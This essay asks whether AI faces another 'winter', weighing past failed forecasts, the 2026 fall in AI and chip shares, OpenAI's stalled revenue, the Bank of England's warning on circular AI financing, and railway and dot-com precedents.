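AI used to be mostly academic work, funded by governments, that rarely left the laboratory. Now investors fund it, companies do most of the work, and the big technology platforms use it widely. Critics used to dismiss AI as empty hype, but now they call it biased, all-powerful and controlled by a few very rich men.

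The shift from government funding to customers and investors matters most for a possible AI winter. AI now has many customers, so it no longer depends on a few officials. But investors can leave much faster than governments, because shareholders can sell in seconds while research grants usually run for years.

During the boom, IBM lost billions of dollars trying to build a healthcare business on Watson, its quiz-show winner, and Amazon lost tens of billions on its Alexa voice assistants. Haigh observes that investors became keener on generative AI even as these earlier products collapsed. This supports the view of AI as many overlapping waves, since a bust in one product did not spread to the next.

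### The goats and the car

Haigh was scornful of chatbots' ability to reason, and tested ChatGPT with the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car and the others goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers the contestant a switch to the remaining door. Switching wins whenever the first choice was wrong, which happens two times in three. ChatGPT explained this correctly.

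Haigh then changed a word or two to make six versions in which switching does not help. ChatGPT recommended switching in all of them. In one version there were only two doors, and the host opened the second to reveal the goat, so the contestant must already have the car, but ChatGPT advised giving it up. Haigh concluded that the program was imitating a familiar explanation without following the logic, and called large language models "engines of bullshit".

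That was a fair criticism of the model he tested, but it is now out of date. The column came out in 2025 and describes the chatbots of about 2024. Developers have since trained models to work through a problem before answering, and these models can solve problems much harder than brainteasers. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a fast program can approximate the best answer to many optimisation problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proof in *The Mathocalypse*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. Haigh's explanation for the correct answers was that the training data already contained them, but that cannot explain proofs that nobody had written before.

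He expected investors to be disappointed even if the technology lived up to the hype.

### Forecasts of a winter from 2018 to 2025

In May 2018 the computer-vision researcher Filip Piekniewski published a blog post called *AI Winter Is Well On Its Way*. He argued that leading researchers sounded less excited than before and that self-driving cars were in trouble. An Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona two months earlier. He also thought neural networks were scaling badly. AlexNet had about 60 million parameters, and he doubted that a network a thousand times larger would be even a hundred times as capable.

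Two years later OpenAI built GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, nearly 3,000 times as many as AlexNet. It helped persuade companies to build even larger models. Piekniewski's predictions about self-driving cars were more accurate. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020, though Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix that year.

In January 2020 the BBC reported that researchers expected interest in AI to cool in the coming years. Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield, liked the term "AI autumn". GPT-3 appeared four months later. In March 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, which argued that scaling laws were only observations and might stop holding. He wanted researchers to combine neural networks with symbolic methods. ChatGPT came out that November. Marcus was forecasting a technical limit more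 than a loss of funding. The later success of language models with proof checkers gives some support to his preference for combining neural and symbolic methods.

Corporate investment fell between 2021 and 2023, then nearly tripled. A forecaster who had predicted a downturn and looked only at investment might have claimed success for those two years.

Later sceptics concentrated on costs. In June 2024 Jim Covello, who ran equity research at the bank Goldman Sachs, argued that AI was so expensive that it would have to solve complex problems to justify the spending, and that it was not designed to do so. AI's mathematical results in 2026 disproved his claim that it was not designed for complex problems, but they did not settle whether the spending was justified, because a company can solve a famous problem without earning enough to pay for its chips. In August 2025 a widely noticed report from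 MIT's Project NANDA found, from interviews, a small survey and a review of public projects, that 95% of organisations had got no measurable return from generative AI. Wilson wrote that year that people widely acknowledged the possibility of a bubble.

The forecasts that relied on a technical limit have done badly because models kept improving, but it is too early to judge those that relied on the price of AI.

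### Share prices

The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, closed at a record high on October 6, 2026, the day OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. A month later it was almost 12% lower. Its worst day was November 5, when it fell 5.5%. According to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026), investors feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the American data-centre capacity due in 2028.

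Investors were already worried about whether AI would earn back what companies were spending on it. Interest rates had risen late in the summer, which hurt companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that borrow to build data centres and rent out the computers in them. Shares in both had fallen by at least half since October 6.

Lenders were so worried about CoreWeave that insuring its debt against a default over five years cost a record 1,267.9 basis points, or about 12.7% of the insured amount each year. If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, the insurer would lose 60%, so a fair price implies a default rate of 0.127/0.6, or about 21% a year. The chance of a default within five years is then 1 − e^(−0.21 × 5), or about 65%. Insurers also charge for taking the risk, so their real estimate was probably lower. The same calculation gives about a 12% chance of default within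 five years for the chipmaker Intel, whose debt insurance also reached a record price.

Chip companies fell further than the market as a whole. Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, gives these closing values for the PHLX Semiconductor Index:

| Date | Index | Change since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 7,083 | |
| June 22, 2026 (record) | 14,635 | +107% |
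| End of September | 12,629 | −14% |
| October 30 | 10,689 | −15% |
| November 30 | 9,439 | −12% |

The chip-share index lost a quarter of its value in October and November. This left it more than a third below its June record, which it would have had to rise 55% to regain, though it was still up by a third for the year. The index had also fallen 20.6% in July but partly recovered by the end of September, so a steep monthly fall was not always followed immediately by another.

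Borrowing made the swings larger. Suppose a hedge fund has $20 million of its own money and $80 million of borrowed money in AI shares. If the shares fall 5%, the fund still owes $80 million but has only $15 million of its own. To return to its original ratio of five dollars of shares for every dollar of its own, it has to sell $20 million of shares, about a fifth of its remaining holding. Such sales push prices down further even if nobody has changed their mind about AI.

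Some of the losses also had causes specific to one company. Nvidia's shares fell 25% in November, while those of Broadcom, which also makes AI chips, fell less than 1%. Nvidia fell another 7.8% on December 4 after a report that it would miss the deadline for filing its accounts. The day before, senators had questioned its founder, Jensen Huang, about the suspected diversion of its chips, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (2026) reports that the chip index fell 6.4% on December 4, just after climbing back above 10,000. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) cites news that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets, a cause more relevant to demand for AI.

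### Revenue

Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of this, and the company's profit was $65.3 billion. It expected to take in about $130 billion in the next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Growth would still be fast, but would slow from 20% to 12% a quarter.

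Overall chip sales were also rising quickly. EconoTimes' *September Chip Sales Rise 146.8% Before Chip Index Falls 12.25%* (2026) reports that the industry sold $172.6 billion of chips in September, up from $69.9 billion a year earlier. The trade association published that figure two days before the chip index's worst fall. Sales figures cover orders that customers have already placed, not the future orders that share prices depend on.

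Judging by Nvidia's share price, many investors did not expect its profits to last. At the end of November a share cost $152.55, and the company had earned $2.70 per share in the latest quarter. At that rate, its earnings per share would add up to the share price in about 14 years without any growth. At the peak of the dot-com boom in 2000, investors paid well over 100 times a year's earnings for Cisco, which made networking equipment, so they needed many years of growth. Nvidia's investors mainly needed its current customers to keep buying.

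Those customers need revenue to cover their spending. OpenAI ended November with about $50 billion in annualized revenue, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, explains that OpenAI calculates this figure by combining its subscription income with a projection for the year based on customers' recent use. The figure is therefore partly a forecast, and two months is a short period. But growth stopped abruptly after revenue rose by 50% between the second and third quarters.

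OpenAI's revenue of $50 billion a year works out to $12.5 billion a quarter, and Nvidia's quarterly data centre revenue was more than eight times that. This comparison leaves out Anthropic, Google and other sellers of AI services, so it does not measure the gap between spending and sales for the whole industry. Still, the pattern resembles the expert-systems boom, when investment also ran far ahead of sales.

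Investors were still funding AI developers, but more selectively. In November, during the worst of the market falls, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest share offering in history, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. That was slightly less than expected, and OpenAI was meanwhile struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round.

### Capability and research activity

AI systems kept improving while shares fell. On November 9, four days after the Nasdaq's worst day, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks. The previous record was 169, and the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. On November 23 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. OpenAI's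 pretraining loss has also fallen faster since February, which is another sign of progress.

Better models did not always bring in more money. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the record set by Claude Fable 5.2, but customers showed little enthusiasm for the GPT-6.2 models and did not increase their spending. A company with one of the two most capable models may still miss its sales target if customers are satisfied with the models they already use or prefer a rival's.

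Research activity is the hardest of the four to judge, because the available counts predate the market falls. The NeurIPS conference (formerly NIPS) received about 12,300 papers in 2023, 15,700 in 2024 and 21,600 in 2025. Researchers submit papers in May for a meeting at the end of the year, so even the 2026 programme could not show the effects of that autumn's falls. If a winter started in November 2026, a drop in submissions would be one of the last signs of it. Language models have also made papers easier to write, so a rising count may overstate the growth in research.

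### The Bank of England's warning

In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that the way companies were paying for AI could spread losses through the financial system. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that AI investment has supported economic growth around the world, but describes the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

The Bank of England expected the biggest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that this was about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The industry, including chipmakers and data-centre operators, was borrowing more than the British government.

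In circular financing, a supplier helps its customers pay for what it sells them. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of revenue, although no outside customer has paid anything yet. If people later buy enough of the developer's services, the investment was a good one. If they don't, the chipmaker loses the value of its stake and also loses a customer, so its revenue falls at the same time.

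The opacity comes from debts that do not appear in a company's main accounts. For example, a technology company may set up a separate firm that borrows $10 billion to build a data centre. The technology company rents the building and guarantees the loan, so it may have to repay the debt if the separate firm fails. The Bank put the cloud companies' total debts and commitments of this kind at more than $4 trillion and said they could come under strain if people lowered their expectations of AI revenue. News such as OpenAI's missed target could have this effect.

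The losses had so far stayed mostly within AI shares. Companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in value in the week that Nvidia announced its record quarter, but the Bank found little effect on other markets. It worried that in a more severe fall, investors with losses on shares might have to sell government bonds as well.

Part of this looks like a cycle in the strict sense, because the boom helped cause its own difficulties. The Bank thinks AI companies may be borrowing enough to push up interest rates around the world, which makes it harder for the weaker ones to borrow. Building data centres also provoked local opposition, and investors expected politicians to act on it. But the Bank also attributes the higher rates to energy prices and conflict in the Middle East, which would have hurt heavily indebted companies in any industry.

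### Railways and the dot-com bust

Investors can lose a great deal of money on a technology that succeeds, and Haigh gives railways and the internet as examples. Railways transformed the United States in the second half of the nineteenth century, but European investors paid for far too many of them. J. P. Morgan made a fortune in the 1880s by buying and combining struggling lines. After a financial panic in 1893, companies that ran about a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt. The network still grew from around 165,000 miles in 1890 to more than 190,000 in 1900.

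The Nasdaq fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. The number of people using the internet rose from about 400 million in 2000 to about a billion in 2005. Cisco, briefly the world's most valuable company, now has higher sales and profits than it did in 2000, but its shares did not pass their 2000 peak until December 2025.

Use of machine learning can keep growing after companies go bankrupt, because bankruptcy wipes out debts without destroying what the borrowers built. Suppose a data centre cost $10 billion, all of it borrowed at 10%. It takes in $2 billion a year and costs $1.2 billion to run, so the owner has only $800 million to pay $1 billion in annual interest and goes bankrupt. A buyer who borrows $5 billion at the same rate to purchase the data centre owes only $500 million a year in interest and makes a profit. The data centre runs throughout, although the original lenders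 lose half their money.

This works only if customers pay more than the running costs. Trains kept moving because fares covered coal and wages. Many expert systems cost too much to maintain, so their owners had no reason to keep them even after writing off the original expense.

Data centres are also less durable than railways. A buyer of cheap track could use it for decades, but AI chips go out of date within a few years. If nobody would lend money to replace the chips, the low prices after a bust would help users only briefly.

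### How a fall in finance could reach research

OpenAI lost $13.5 billion from its operations in the latest quarter, according to Landymore. Investors or lenders have to cover such losses. If they refused, the company would have to cut spending, most likely on large training runs that do not yet bring in revenue. Haigh writes that most leading technology companies now pay only for research directly connected to possible products, unlike Bell Labs and IBM in the past. If those products disappointed, companies would have an obvious reason to cut the research.

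Other developers have more protection. Google earns most of its money from advertising and can pay for research out of profits. Anthropic's $81 billion would cover six quarters of losses as large as OpenAI's. Long contracts for buildings and chips would also keep construction going for a while.

Universities depend less directly on investors, because governments pay for much of their research. But a bust could still affect them by reducing the number of students, which would leave fewer researchers several years later. After the dot-com collapse, the number of new computer science students at American research universities roughly halved between 2000 and 2006, by the Computing Research Association's count, even though the internet was still growing.

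A bust might help some researchers. If data-centre owners had to rent out their computers cheaply, university groups could run experiments that only companies can now afford. Scarcer money would also make methods that need less computing power more valuable, such as those that let Magic match a much more expensive model. A bust could therefore change what researchers study and who employs them as much as it reduces the amount of research.

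### The case for and against another 1980s

People who expect a repeat of the 1980s can point to several similarities. Suppliers are selling equipment much faster than the best-known customer is increasing its revenue. The industry depends on forecasts of future sales, as expert-systems companies did. Cheaper competitors could undercut the leaders, as ordinary workstations undercut Lisp machines. The Bank of England notes that open-weight models, which anyone can download, could run more cheaply than the leading companies' own. That would hurt those companies' investors but benefit users.

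The industry responds that demand is real and still at an early stage. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said "Our momentum is real" when announcing the company's results. OpenAI's spokesman said the industry was in the very early stages of realising the technology's economic potential. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI pointed to its advertising and cybersecurity businesses as sources of growth.

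Expert systems disappeared from business, at least under that name, but AI's paying users are a good reason to doubt that it will do the same. Customers already spend tens of billions of dollars a year on AI, and unlike expert systems, it doesn't need someone to write a new rule each time a product changes. But paying users did not protect investors in railways or in Cisco. Continuing progress doesn't protect investors either, since a better model can make last year's model and the chips bought to run it less valuable. After the November 5 fall, Ted Parkhill of Incline Investment Management said he had no doubt that AI would transform the world in the long run, but did not think this meant that every AI share was worth its price.

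The disagreement could narrow if developers published what they earn from existing models separately from what they spend on the next ones. A company that profits on each answer it sells but loses money on research could survive a bust by training less. If it loses money on each answer, it would have to raise its prices and might lose customers. OpenAI's quarterly loss includes spending on both answers and research, so it does not show which position OpenAI is in.
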